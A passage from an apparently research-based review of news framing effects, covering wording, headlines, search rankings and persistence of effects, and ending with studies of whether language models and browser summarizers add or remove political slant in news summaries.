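Survey experiments that Djourelova collected suggest that mentioning immigrants' legal status affects views more than the choice of label for it. Of five studies that compared "undocumented" with "illegal" or a similar pair, three found that the milder label lowered hostile or restrictive views by about 8 to 11 percent, and two found no effect. One of the five, by Rucker, Murphy and Quintanilla, also tested leaving the status out. Replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" lowered such views by 9 percent, and replacing it with "immigrants"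 lowered them by 29 percent.

### Who killed the man

Grammar can also remove information. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) examines how American television news describes killings by the police. Critics had long complained that sentences in which a man "dies" in an "officer-involved shooting" obscure the officer's role. The researchers searched the captions of news broadcasts from 2013 to 2019 and found 466,636 sentences about killings, some by police officers and some by civilians. They counted four constructions that blur responsibility: the passive voice, a sentence that doesn't mention the killer, a noun in place of the verb ("shooting"), and a verb such as "die" that doesn't imply a killer.

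About 36 percent of the police sentences used at least one of these constructions, compared with 29 percent of the civilian ones. The civilian stories all named a suspect, so not knowing who did it can't explain the gap. In the first sentence of a story, when viewers are most likely to be paying attention, the constructions were about 40 percent more common in police stories than in civilian ones.

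To test whether any of this affects an audience, Moreno-Medina and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 2,402 Americans. Each person read one of four versions of a story about the same killing, consisting of a headline and four sentences. At the end, they retold the story in their own words. Two assistants coded half of the retellings without knowing which version each person had read.

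| Version | Headline, shortened | Retellings in which an officer shot or killed the man | Retellings in the active voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A police officer killed a 52-year-old man | 92% | 73% |
| Passive | A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer | 91% | 59% |
| No agent | A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting | 90% | 46% |
| Intransitive | A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting | 76% | 38% |

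Using the passive voice made no significant difference to readers' judgements when the sentence still mentioned the officer at the end. But the two versions that did not explicitly mention a killer together lowered the share of people who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, and support for legal penalties by 8 percent.

The same experiment also tested the effect of a fact by adding, to a random half of the stories, a clause saying that the dead man was reportedly armed. That clause also lowered the share who held the officer responsible by 9 points, so vague wording reduced blame as much as a report of a weapon did. The report of a weapon had a much larger effect than vague wording on support for legal penalties, which it reduced by 22 percent. The effects of vague wording also looked larger in stories that didn't mention a weapon, although that difference could be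 chance.

The table's third column helps explain why. Nearly everyone who read the active, passive or no-agent version understood that an officer had shot the man. Among people who read that he "died", almost a quarter didn't say so. Some of them had presumably missed it, and so had less reason to blame the officer. Readers of the no-agent version had the information but seem to have reacted to it differently. The last column shows that people also copied the grammar of what they had read, so vague wording can persist when readers retell the story.

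The researchers' evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Americans who answered a political survey just after local coverage full of such constructions were slightly more favourable to police funding. Stories that aired in the week after the survey showed no such relationship, which is reassuring because they could not have influenced the answers. But the coefficient in the regression table is only 0.034 on a five-point scale, about 1 percent of the average answer, so the true effect may be close to zero. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the 9.5 percent rise that the researchers derive in their text from a much smaller change in language.

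As at AP, the wording seems to come from the sources reporters rely on. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found no sign that conservative owners or audiences explain it. For the six police departments they examined, television reports of a shooting tended to be vaguer when the department's statement was vaguer. A hurried reporter who copies a press release's phrasing can pass on its slant without sharing its purpose.

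### Tone and information

The retelling task suggests a way to separate the two kinds of wording. A researcher can give each version to a different group, ask each person what happened, and compare the answers. If the answers contain the same facts, the wording changed only the tone (or perhaps the vividness). If the facts differ, the wording carried information, so the versions weren't equivalent.

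"Hike" and "adjustment" would probably pass as tone. Readers learn nothing more about Port Ellery's fare from "hike" than from "rise", except that the writer seems to dislike the increase. Replacing "killed" with "died" changes more than tone, and so do many small words about certainty. For example, "the agency says the fare will bring in $9 million" has three more words than "the fare will bring in $9 million", and from them the reader learns that the figure comes from someone with an interest in it.

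Readers notice some differences in causal wording but miss others. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How Readers Understand Causal and Correlational Expressions Used in News Headlines*, asked people how strongly various headlines implied that one thing caused another. People rated "makes" and "increases" highest, then "can make", and then a group that included "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with". They didn't reliably distinguish between the phrases in that last group, although a scientist would, because "linked to" reports only a correlation. A writer who replaces "linked to" with "makes" therefore changes what readers believe the research found. Replacing it with "might cause" also makes the sentence less accurate, but most readers won't notice.

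Political metaphors are a good test of tone because writers use so many of them. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants in total. Each study compared a metaphorical message with a plain one and measured whether people's views moved in the direction the metaphor implied. The average effect was d = 0.11, about half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

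The average combines two groups of studies with different results. In 55 studies, the metaphor was in the wording. A text about the euro crisis, for example, might say the currency was "under fire" and "losing ground". The average d in these studies was 0.04, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the metaphorical text would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the plain text about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. In the other 36 studies, the metaphor organised the whole message, with or without metaphorical wording. For example, a story that treats an election as a contest may describe the candidates' tactics and who is ahead without using any sporting terms. The average d in these studies was 0.22.

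Brugman and colleagues take this as evidence about how metaphors work at two levels. A simpler explanation is that the second group of studies changed the content. A story about tactics leaves less room for the candidates' policies, so its readers received different information. A fivefold difference in effect is about what one would expect if information matters more than word choice.

Metaphorical words had almost no effect on attitudes (0.03), but they had a larger effect on beliefs (0.27), such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is. For example, calling a crisis a disease may lead people to believe that somebody can cure it, but not to like the government any better. The estimate for beliefs comes from only 16 studies, and its margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.48. All of these figures may be a little too high, because studies in journals found larger effects (0.13) than dissertations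 and conference papers did (0.05).

### What comes first

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing a stranger: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. People who heard the list in this order formed a better opinion of the stranger than people who heard it in reverse. Psychologists call this primacy, the extra weight of whatever comes early. Asch thought that the first words change the meaning of the later ones, so that "critical" sounds like good judgement in an intelligent person but like spite in an envious one.

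Anchoring is a similar effect with numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. People start from the number they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it, even if they watched it come up by chance. The first number in a news story is usually relevant, which gives readers a better reason to stay close to it. The $9 million from the Port Ellery fare rise looks small in an article that opens with the agency's $24 million deficit, and large in one that opens with the 30 cents.

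Whether people are swayed more by what they read first or last can depend on timing. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion* (1959), Miller and Campbell had people read both sides of a damages trial. When people read both sides in one sitting and gave their verdict a week later, the side they read first did better. When they read the sides a week apart and gave their verdict right after the second, the side they read last did better. With no delay, order made little difference. By that logic, sentence order shouldn't much affect someone who reads all of a 75-word summary and forms an opinion immediately.

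The first position is even stronger in news, for two reasons. First, reporters conventionally put the most important fact in the headline and opening sentence, and readers know this, so they take a fact's position as a sign of its importance. The hostile summary puts the planned cuts to evening routes last, which implies that the cuts are a detail. Second, many people never reach the last sentence. Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without Clicking on News in Social Media*, examined over 35 million links posted on Facebook and found that about three quarters of shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. Those people had only the headline and the rest of the preview to go on, so they would have missed any fact that an editor moved from the headline to the tenth paragraph.

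Headlines also affect people who go on to read the article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, using accurate headlines that stressed a minor point. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 percent over the past year after falling by 10 percent over a decade. Everyone read the same text, under a headline that stressed either the small rise or the long fall.

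With factual articles like that one, people remembered the details that matched the headline better than those that didn't, but they still drew sensible conclusions when asked what would happen next. With opinion pieces, the headline skewed their conclusions. One piece, on genetically modified food, set an expert's reassurance against a layperson's worries. People who read it under an alarming headline expected more harm to public health than the article justified. In a second experiment, the article showed a photograph of one person while the headline was about another. The headline still influenced what readers thought of the face, so they could come to partly suspect an innocent person of a crime.

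Ecker and colleagues suggest that a headline affects what readers look for in an article, and that readers then find it hard to revise their first understanding. Their experiments used small groups of students, so the pattern across kinds of article may not be reliable. The general result is still plausible, and it means that an accurate article doesn't fully correct the impression left by a one-sided headline.

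### Headlines and the next search

A headline could also influence what people look up afterwards. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) had 600 Americans search for news on a page resembling Google News. After each search, a language model sorted the top 50 headlines by frame. Some participants saw three headlines about conflict, for instance, while others saw three about political strategy or three about individuals' experiences. A control group saw the top three results regardless of frame. Participants then picked a headline and typed a new search, for a total of six rounds.

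People's searches partly followed the headline they had just picked, although their previous search was a better predictor of the next one. The effects of the frames were smaller and less consistent. People who saw headlines about conflict or strategy wrote searches that were less similar to the headline they had chosen than the control group's searches were. After one round, the conflict group's new searches also brought up more headlines about conflict, by 8.9 percentage points relative to the control group. No other frame clearly led to searches that brought up more headlines with the same frame. With five frames to test, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 7 percent of the time. The effect also didn't build up over the six rounds.

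This is also hard to treat as evidence about wording, because Poudel and colleagues filtered headlines rather than rewriting them. The conflict group therefore saw stories about different events from those the control group saw. Someone who has just read about a border clash may search for more on it because of the clash itself, regardless of how the headline presented it. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same stories under different headlines.

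### Ranked results

Search engines rank whole articles. The best-known experiments on the effect of this ranking are in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* by Epstein and Robertson (2015), who recruited 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India over five experiments. Most of the American participants used a mock search engine to learn about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom they hardly knew. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but the order varied by group. One group saw pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the second at the top, and a third saw a mixture.

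Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. They found that many people didn't notice the bias, and that even more missed it when a single result for the other candidate appeared near the top.

The figure of 20 percent is easy to misread. It is the growth in the favoured candidate's support:

(supporters after searching − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

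If 100 of 200 undecided voters lean towards a candidate before searching and 120 do afterwards, the candidate's support has grown by 20 percent, but only 10 percent of the group has moved. If undecided voters make up a tenth of the electorate and all of them use the same slanted search engine, the candidate gains one percentage point overall, which could still decide a close election.

Conditions in the Australian experiments were also unusually favorable to the effect. Participants had no party loyalty, advertising or arguments from friends to influence them, and the search engine was their only source. In India, where Epstein and Robertson studied real voters during the 2014 national election, the initial effect was only about half of that 20 percent. All of the experiments measured preferences right after the search, so they don't show how long such a shift lasts.

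A deeper criticism is that a slanted ranking could change minds without order influencing how people judge what they read. People mostly click near the top, so those who see a slanted ranking also read a slanted set of pages. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (*In Google We Trust*, 2007) tracked students' eyes while they searched and found that the students favoured the top results even when the researchers had secretly put less relevant ones there.

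In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) showed people with mild opinions a set of search results that was balanced overall, and varied only which side came first. Opinions changed by about the same amount whichever side was on top. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards whichever side made up most of the results they had looked at. If that holds up, the order of search results works largely as a form of selection, because it determines which results people see before they stop scrolling. A model-written summary above the links gives them a reason to stop sooner.

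## How large and how lasting are these effects?

The opening phrase of a survey question changed support for a hate group's rally by 40 points, while metaphorical words barely changed attitudes. Individual experiments vary so much that one can be found to support nearly any view of the media's power, so an average over many is more informative. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, in which people met competing frames.

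Suppose a town is evenly divided over a policy, and two groups of residents read opposing articles that produce a medium effect (d = 0.5). About 60 percent of one group and about 40 percent of the other would then support the policy. With a small effect (d = 0.2), the figures would be 54 and 46 percent.

People who think the news has strong effects can fairly object that most experiments test one article, while real readers meet hundreds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day's coverage shifts a reader by 0.02 standard deviations, always in the same direction, and that 95 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next day. The total will level off at

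0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0.4

An experiment would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a single day's effect. The Associated Press's ban on "illegal immigrant" is consistent with this, since it slightly shifted opinion across whole counties by removing a phrase that readers had seen for years.

Sceptics can reply that changed opinions seldom lead to changed actions. The AP ban had no measurable effect on voting. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, though, so news about an obscure subject may well have a larger effect. Average effects in published experiments also tend to be too high, as in the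 metaphor research, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

### When readers meet the other side

The political scientists Chong and Druckman did the best-known work on competition between frames. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they asked one group of people how persuasive they found arguments about a proposal to manage urban growth, then had other people read the arguments. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and economic cost was a strong argument against it. An argument about whether voters were competent to decide such matters was weak.

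People who read one strong frame moved in its direction. People who read strong frames from both sides ended up close to people who had read neither. A weak opposing frame did little to offset a strong one, and sometimes pushed people further towards the strong frame's side.

A simple model that Arendt and colleagues describe shows how strong frames can cancel. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum of beliefs:

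attitude = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …

Each b is how good or bad a belief makes the policy look, and each w is the weight the person gives to that belief. Suppose a Port Ellery resident believes that the fare rise saves evening buses (+3) and that it hurts poor riders (−2). With a weight of 0.5 on each belief, the resident's attitude is +0.5. An article about the buses might change the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which would raise the attitude to +1.5. An article about poor riders might instead change them to 0.3 and 0.7, which would lower the attitude to −0.5. Somebody who reads both articles has reason to weight the two beliefs equally again, which would return the attitude to +0.5.

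A weak counter-frame doesn't change how much weight readers give each consideration, because they don't think its point matters. They may also take a poor argument as a sign that the opponents have no better one. Reporters often try to balance an article by ending it with a line from a critic, but if that line is weak, it may not offset the article's slant and may even strengthen it.

Timing matters as well. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman tested different sequences of messages. Competing frames cancelled when people read them at the same time. When days or weeks separated the frames, most people leaned towards the more recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Suppose that each frame moves a reader by 0.4 and loses half its effect in a week. Someone who reads a favourable article, and then an equally strong hostile one a week later, will stand at

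(0.4 × ½) − 0.4 = −0.2

right after the second article. The coverage was perfectly balanced over the week, but the reader still leans towards whichever side came last.

People who evaluated the arguments carefully as they read, however, gave more weight to the earlier frame. The time between the frames also matters. In *The duration of news framing effects … how long?*, the communication researchers Lecheler and de Vreese describe an experiment of theirs in which a second, opposing frame had no significant advantage if it followed the first within a day.

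Readers can also get counter-frames from each other. For *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson had people read one version of an article about campaign finance reform and then discuss it in small groups. The frame's effect survived when everyone in a group had read the same version, but disappeared when some had read an opposing one.

### How long the effects last

To measure how long a framing effect lasts, researchers have people read a framed article, then ask their opinions right away and again days or weeks later. Lecheler and de Vreese reviewed this work in *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016). Most of the studies found effects that persisted beyond the first questionnaire, but how long depended heavily on whether people also saw competing frames.

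One experiment by Lecheler and de Vreese suggests that these effects can last. They used a frame about economic consequences and asked for opinions again after a day, a week and two weeks. The effect was surprisingly persistent. Druckman and Nelson, by contrast, found that the effect of their campaign finance article had disappeared after ten days.

The subject of the article may explain some of the disagreement. Lecheler and de Vreese note that effects last longer on subjects that get little news coverage, probably because people hear little more about them before the second questionnaire. For example, Tewksbury, Jones and Peske (2000), in *The Interaction of News and Advocate Frames*, used articles about large pig farms and still found effects three weeks later. If this explanation is right, how long a frame's effect lasts depends on how soon the reader sees something else on the same subject,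 which could take a day for a story about a president and years for one about the Port Ellery transit board.

The tone of a frame also seems to matter. In Vishwanath's experiment on the adoption of new technology, negative frames had stronger and longer-lasting effects than positive ones. Lecheler and de Vreese suggest that people find negative information easier to understand and to fit into what they already think.

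Most of these studies measured opinion only twice, so it is hard to tell from them how long an effect would last. Suppose an effect is 0.4 at first and 0.2 two weeks later. If it is falling at a steady rate, it will be gone after another two weeks. But if it dropped to 0.2 on the second day and stayed there, it might last for months. Researchers also rarely explain why they waited ten days rather than thirty, and Lecheler and de Vreese know of no study that has tested for permanent effects on opinion.

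The case for strong effects relied on repetition, but the evidence that repetition strengthens effects is mixed. Lecheler and Keer, with two colleagues, showed people news frames in four sessions over 42 days. Repetition helped the effect last but didn't make it much larger. In another experiment, with 1,324 people, repeating a frame didn't consistently strengthen its effect on opinion either. Chong and Druckman concluded that repetition plays a minor role and matters only for strong frames. The estimate based on 0.02 a day is therefore too high, because it adds as much for the hundredth article as for the first. Steady coverage probably does more to maintain a modest shift than to build a large one. That would fit the finding that attitude changes faded among the Fox viewers who had watched CNN for a month.

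### Why experiments may mislead

Experimenters usually decide what their participants read or watch. Outside the laboratory, people choose for themselves and often avoid news they expect to disagree with. Arendt and colleagues tested how much this matters using two Austrian television commentators. Günther Mayr, head of science at the public broadcaster ORF, explained the pandemic to a large audience, while Ferdinand Wegscheider ran a weekly programme on the private channel Servus TV. Critics accused ORF of exaggerating the danger and Wegscheider of playing it down. In a survey of 1,176 Austrians, regular viewers of each man tended to share his outlook, though they might have picked him for that reason.

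The researchers then made a video of about four minutes from each man's commentaries. They randomly divided 796 people into two arms. In one arm, they randomly assigned each person a video of Mayr, Wegscheider, or a man talking about the importance of drinking water. In the other, people said which commentator they would have preferred to watch in recent weeks, and then watched him. Everyone answered the same questions before and after watching.

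Among viewers who were assigned a commentator, neither man moved opinion in his own direction. Those assigned Wegscheider even rated the virus as slightly more dangerous afterwards, at 5.60 on a seven-point scale, up from 5.46. But among viewers who chose their commentator, those who picked Mayr rated the danger 0.60 points higher than those who picked Wegscheider, and their support for the government's measures was 0.49 points higher. These differences, which are adjusted for viewers' earlier answers, correspond to d values of roughly 0.4 and 0.3.

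An average over assigned viewers can hide effects like these. In the arm with a choice, 83 percent picked Mayr, so most of the people assigned to Wegscheider would presumably have avoided him. Suppose, with invented effects, that his video lowers fear by 0.4 points among the 17 percent who like him and raises it by 0.2 points among everyone else:

(0.17 × −0.4) + (0.83 × 0.2) ≈ +0.1

An experimenter would conclude that the video slightly raises fear, although it does the opposite to the people who actually watch the programme.

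However, the evidence from the people who chose is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised who got a choice, but not what they chose, and those who picked Mayr were already much more worried about the virus. A short questionnaire measures worry imprecisely. If a very worried person happens to give a low answer the first time, their second answer will probably be higher, even if the video did nothing. Adjusting for the first answer only partly corrects for this. A rough calculation from the reliability of the questionnaires suggests that this measurement error could produce as much as two thirds of the gap between the two groups. The true share is probably lower, because people tend to repeat answers they gave a few minutes earlier.

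Letting people choose what they read can also make an effect last longer. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) ran four sessions over three weeks on health care policy, and let some participants pick which articles to read. Those participants mostly kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames, partly because they kept choosing articles that agreed with their opinion. Their opinions were about as stable as those of people who had read the first frame several times. So an early frame can last longer among people who choose their news than it would in an experiment that assigns the articles, and these people may be harder to reach with an opposing frame.

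Participants may also have absorbed a frame from the news before an experiment begins, a problem Druckman and Leeper (2012) call pretreatment in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*. The experiment would then show little effect, as would a painkiller trial in which everyone had just taken a painkiller. In Arendt and colleagues' survey, 74 percent of people had recently seen Mayr's commentary at least once and 36 percent had seen Wegscheider's, so the assigned viewers in the experiment may already have been familiar with what they were shown. Where pretreatment is common, experiments underestimate how much a frame has moved opinion in total, though they may correctly estimate the effect of one more article.

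The third problem is that emphasis frames often contain new information, so readers may be learning something rather than responding to the emphasis. Leeper and Slothuus (2015) conclude that information changes opinions more than emphasis does, as the full title of their paper states: *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions*. In the weighted sum, pure emphasis changes a w, while new information adds a belief. A Port Ellery resident who first hears about the evening routes from a news story is adding a belief, because they had no existing belief about the routes to weight more heavily.

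An experimenter could separate the effect of learning new facts from the effect of emphasis by giving everyone the same facts beforehand and then varying only the emphasis. If the effect mostly disappears, it came mostly from learning. Metaphorical words add few facts and have small effects, which is consistent with Leeper and Slothuus's view. The Klan rally experiment is some evidence against their view, because the television report changed how much weight students gave to considerations they apparently already knew.

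If the effect is mostly learning, it fits Amsalem and Zoizner's conclusion that citizens are more competent than some scholars believe. But readers can still form a false picture if they assume a slanted article gives a fair sample of the facts.

### Who changes their mind

Frames have the most effect on people who don't yet have a firm opinion. Matthes and Schemer (2012) showed people one frame and then an opposing frame ten days later. The second frame was less likely to cancel the first frame's effect on people who had become certain of their opinion. Certainty can therefore make a first impression harder to change, even when it is slanted.

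People are also easier to sway when they don't know the issue well, up to a point. Lecheler and de Vreese found the most persistent effects among people with moderate political knowledge. Experts fit the article into a view they already hold, while people who know very little may not understand why its point matters, and soon forget it. In a model by Baden and Lecheler (2012), a frame has a lasting effect if it is partly new to the reader and the reader knows enough to make sense of it. By that account, the Port Ellery summaries would most affect a reader who understands city budgets but hasn't followed the fare dispute.

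A frame can have no effect if people don't trust its source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave people the same frames but attributed them to different sources. A frame about aid to the poor moved opinion when it was attributed to Colin Powell, a former general whom participants respected, but not when it was attributed to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. A frame about a Klan rally moved opinion when it was attributed to the New York Times, but not when it was attributed to the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid.

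### A range for one exposure

Any benchmark for a single exposure is partly a judgement, because the experiments differ in subject, audience and design. The ranges below compare two groups that read opposing versions and answer immediately. The last column shows the gap in support between the groups, assuming opinion is evenly divided overall.

| What differs between the versions | Plausible d | Gap in support |
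|---|---|---|
| Tone only, with the same information | 0 to 0.1 | Up to 4 points |
| Facts or emphasis, on an unfamiliar subject with no counter-frame | 0.2 to 0.5 | 8 to 20 points |
| Facts or emphasis, on a familiar subject or with a strong counter-frame | 0 to 0.2 | Up to 8 points |

The disease problem's effect, about 0.60, is above all of these ranges, but few news stories present a choice between a certainty and a gamble. Wording that hides who did something belongs in the same category as differences in facts. Comparing one slanted version with a control group, instead of with the opposite version, should produce roughly half of these values. After two weeks, anywhere from none to nearly all of the effect may remain. Effects on behaviour will probably be close to zero throughout.

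By this standard, a difference of d = 0.3 between readers of two oppositely slanted chatbot summaries would be ordinary if the subject was unfamiliar, but surprisingly large if the summaries differed only in tone or if the readers had also seen a strong case for the other side.

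## Do language models add slant or remove it when they retell the news?

A language model that retells a news story can pass on the article's slant, tone it down or add its own. Studies of how often each happens seem to conflict. Several teams found that models frame stories more often than human journalists do, change their tone, or write one-sided articles from balanced material. But another team audited the summaries that web browsers offer and found that most of the change was towards neutrality. Much of the conflict arises because the teams gave the models different tasks and compared the results with different baselines. All of them were looking for default slant, which appears without anyone asking for it, although one team came close to asking for it.

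### One-sentence summaries of BBC stories

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) built a benchmark called FIFO from BBC News articles, each with a one-sentence reference summary written by a person. The benchmark also contains 15,499 summaries by 27 language models and older summarising systems.

One of the articles was about meat in South Africa. The human writer reported, citing a study, that "donkey, water buffalo and goat meat have been sold as burgers and sausages". One of the systems wrote about "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi count the human sentence as unframed and the system's sentence as framed, because it pushes readers towards a judgement of the event. (It is also just a bad sentence. All meat products contain animals, and readers no longer learn which animals these were or how anyone knows.)

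They called a summary framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, whether by emphasis, omission, loaded words or blame. Three OpenAI models voted on every summary, and an expert in linguistics labelled 320 of them by hand. The expert agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" verdicts, but also found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the jury had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the jury's count:

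framing rate = 0.778 × share flagged + 0.163 × share not flagged

If the jury flags 60 of a system's 100 summaries, the corrected rate is

(0.778 × 0.60) + (0.163 × 0.40) ≈ 0.53

or 53 percent. The formula confines every rate to between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, even for a system that never frames anything or always does. It also shrinks differences, so that a 10-point gap in flags becomes a gap of about 6 points. And both figures come from one mixed sample. A flag is better evidence where framing is common, just as a positive medical test is more convincing where the disease is common, so the formula probably overstates framing on subjects where it is rare and understates it where it is common.

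By this measure, the corrected framing rate for the human writers' summaries was about 53 percent on politics and 31 percent on health and science. Most of the larger systems, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, framed more often than the human writers, and on politics nearly all of them did. Smaller systems often framed less than people, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that many of these systems' summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Systems with extra training on the BBC's own reference summaries also framed less, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points, so a model can apparently learn a newsroom's restraint from examples.

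These results are dated, since the summaries come from 2024 collections and some of the systems, such as GPT-2, were already years old. Length may also have made the comparison unfair. Pastorino and Moosavi report that framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. Many systems therefore seem to have written a paragraph where the BBC's writer wrote a sentence, and a paragraph has more room for interpretation. However, they found only a weak correlation between length and framing.

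A bigger limitation is that FIFO has labels for the summaries but not for the articles, so it counts a frame the system added in the same way as one it copied from the article. The system that called the meat sales a scandal may have added that frame, or it may have repeated the BBC reporter's frame, which the human summariser removed.

### A change of tone in either direction

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) compared language models' summaries with their sources. Averaged over the models they tested, the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.42 percent of cases, which they describe as framing bias.

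An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that the researchers used 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and any mismatch counted as a change. The measure therefore treats removing anger from an interview the same as adding it.

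For the news interviews, the earlier version also breaks the changes down by direction. Adding up the categories gives these shares of all summaries:

| Model | Moved away from neutral | Moved towards neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 9.9% | 15.5% |

All four models removed tone slightly more often than they added it. Some of the measured changes are presumably noise, because a classifier will sometimes give different labels to two texts with the same tone. So the 26 percent figure shows that summaries often differ in tone from their sources, but it is not the share of summaries to which a model added slant.

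Alessa and colleagues also found that summaries favoured early material in 10.12 percent of cases. In the earlier version, they split each source into thirds and used software to score the summary's similarity to each. A summary counted as favouring early material if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. The count doesn't subtract summaries that favoured the middle by the same margin, so even a model with no preference could score above zero.

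Favouring the beginning of an ordinary news article is often right, since reporters put the most important facts first. It is harder to defend for an interview, where a politician may make the crucial admission halfway through.

### Summaries in three web browsers

The studies above tested models with the researchers' own instructions. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested what ordinary users get when they click the summary button in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge or Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. They took political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser and saved the summary. All three browsers gave usable summaries for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

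GPT-5.2 rated every article and every summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. Its instructions were to judge the author's own presentation and ignore the politics of people the author quoted. It rated 2,919 articles as left-leaning, 2,477 as right-leaning and 8,381 as neutral.

On average, 28.3 percent of the left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of the right-leaning ones got a summary with less slant, or about 31 percent overall. The other 69 percent kept roughly the slant they had. The browsers differed a lot:

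| Browser | Left-leaning articles softened | Right-leaning articles softened | Texts rated neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source articles | – | – | 60.8% |
| Edge | 34% | 53% | 74.8% |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% | 67.9% |
| Comet | 21% | 19% | 62.7% |

Xia and colleagues give two figures for neutral articles that don't seem to fit together. They write that 94.7 percent of neutral articles got neutral summaries, which leaves 5.3 percent that didn't, but also that summaries introduced ideological bias into only 2.6 percent. The 2.6 percent is probably an average of two rates, one for articles that moved left and one for articles that moved right, just as their overall figure of 30.8 percent is the average of 28.3 and 33.3. If so, the two rates add up to about 5.3 percent, and the share of neutral articles that gained a lean is about twice the reported 2.6 percent, though still small.

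The average browser softened about 1,650 slanted articles and added slant to about 440 neutral ones. Some of these apparent changes must be labeling errors by GPT-5.2. In a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, it agreed with a human annotator about ideology 80 percent of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other.

If the browsers had changed nothing and GPT-5.2 had rated some texts wrongly at random, about as many articles would have seemed to become neutral as to stop being neutral. Random error could therefore explain roughly 440 of the 1,650 softened articles, but not the rest. Comet, however, may have removed very little slant. Its summaries were neutral only 2 points more often than the articles, so nearly as many articles stopped being neutral as became neutral.

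This argument doesn't cover errors that affect summaries more than articles. A summary is shorter and drier than the article, so a judge may call it neutral only because it gives too little evidence of slant. Readers may also see it as neutral for this reason.

The summaries were mostly accurate. The source article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the most common error was misattribution, which often happened when a summary merged two people's statements. For example, if an official says a raid is coming and an activist says it will involve 200 agents, a merged summary attributes both claims to both people, which makes the activist's number seem to have official backing.

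### Republicans and Democrats

GPT-5.2 also rated whether each text was positive, neutral or negative about each party. The browsers softened 41.2 percent of the articles that favoured Republicans, but 22.6 percent of those hostile to them. For Democrats the two figures were almost the same, 34.9 and 33.3 percent.

Xia and colleagues think the source articles explain at least part of this apparent bias against Republicans. They read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Favourable articles mostly showed approval through upbeat phrasing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. In hostile articles, the criticism was more often the substance of the story, so a summary had to keep it. Articles hostile to Republicans tended to focus entirely on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats often came up in passing in articles that mainly praised Republicans. The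 ratings fit this pattern, since 27 percent of the anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while only 14 percent of the anti-Republican ones were also pro-Democratic.

The explanation is plausible, but 20 articles are weak evidence for it, and it doesn't fully explain Edge's results. Edge softened right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two alike. Edge usually opened its summaries by promising something "clear" and "concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6 percent of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of those of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may really be biased here.

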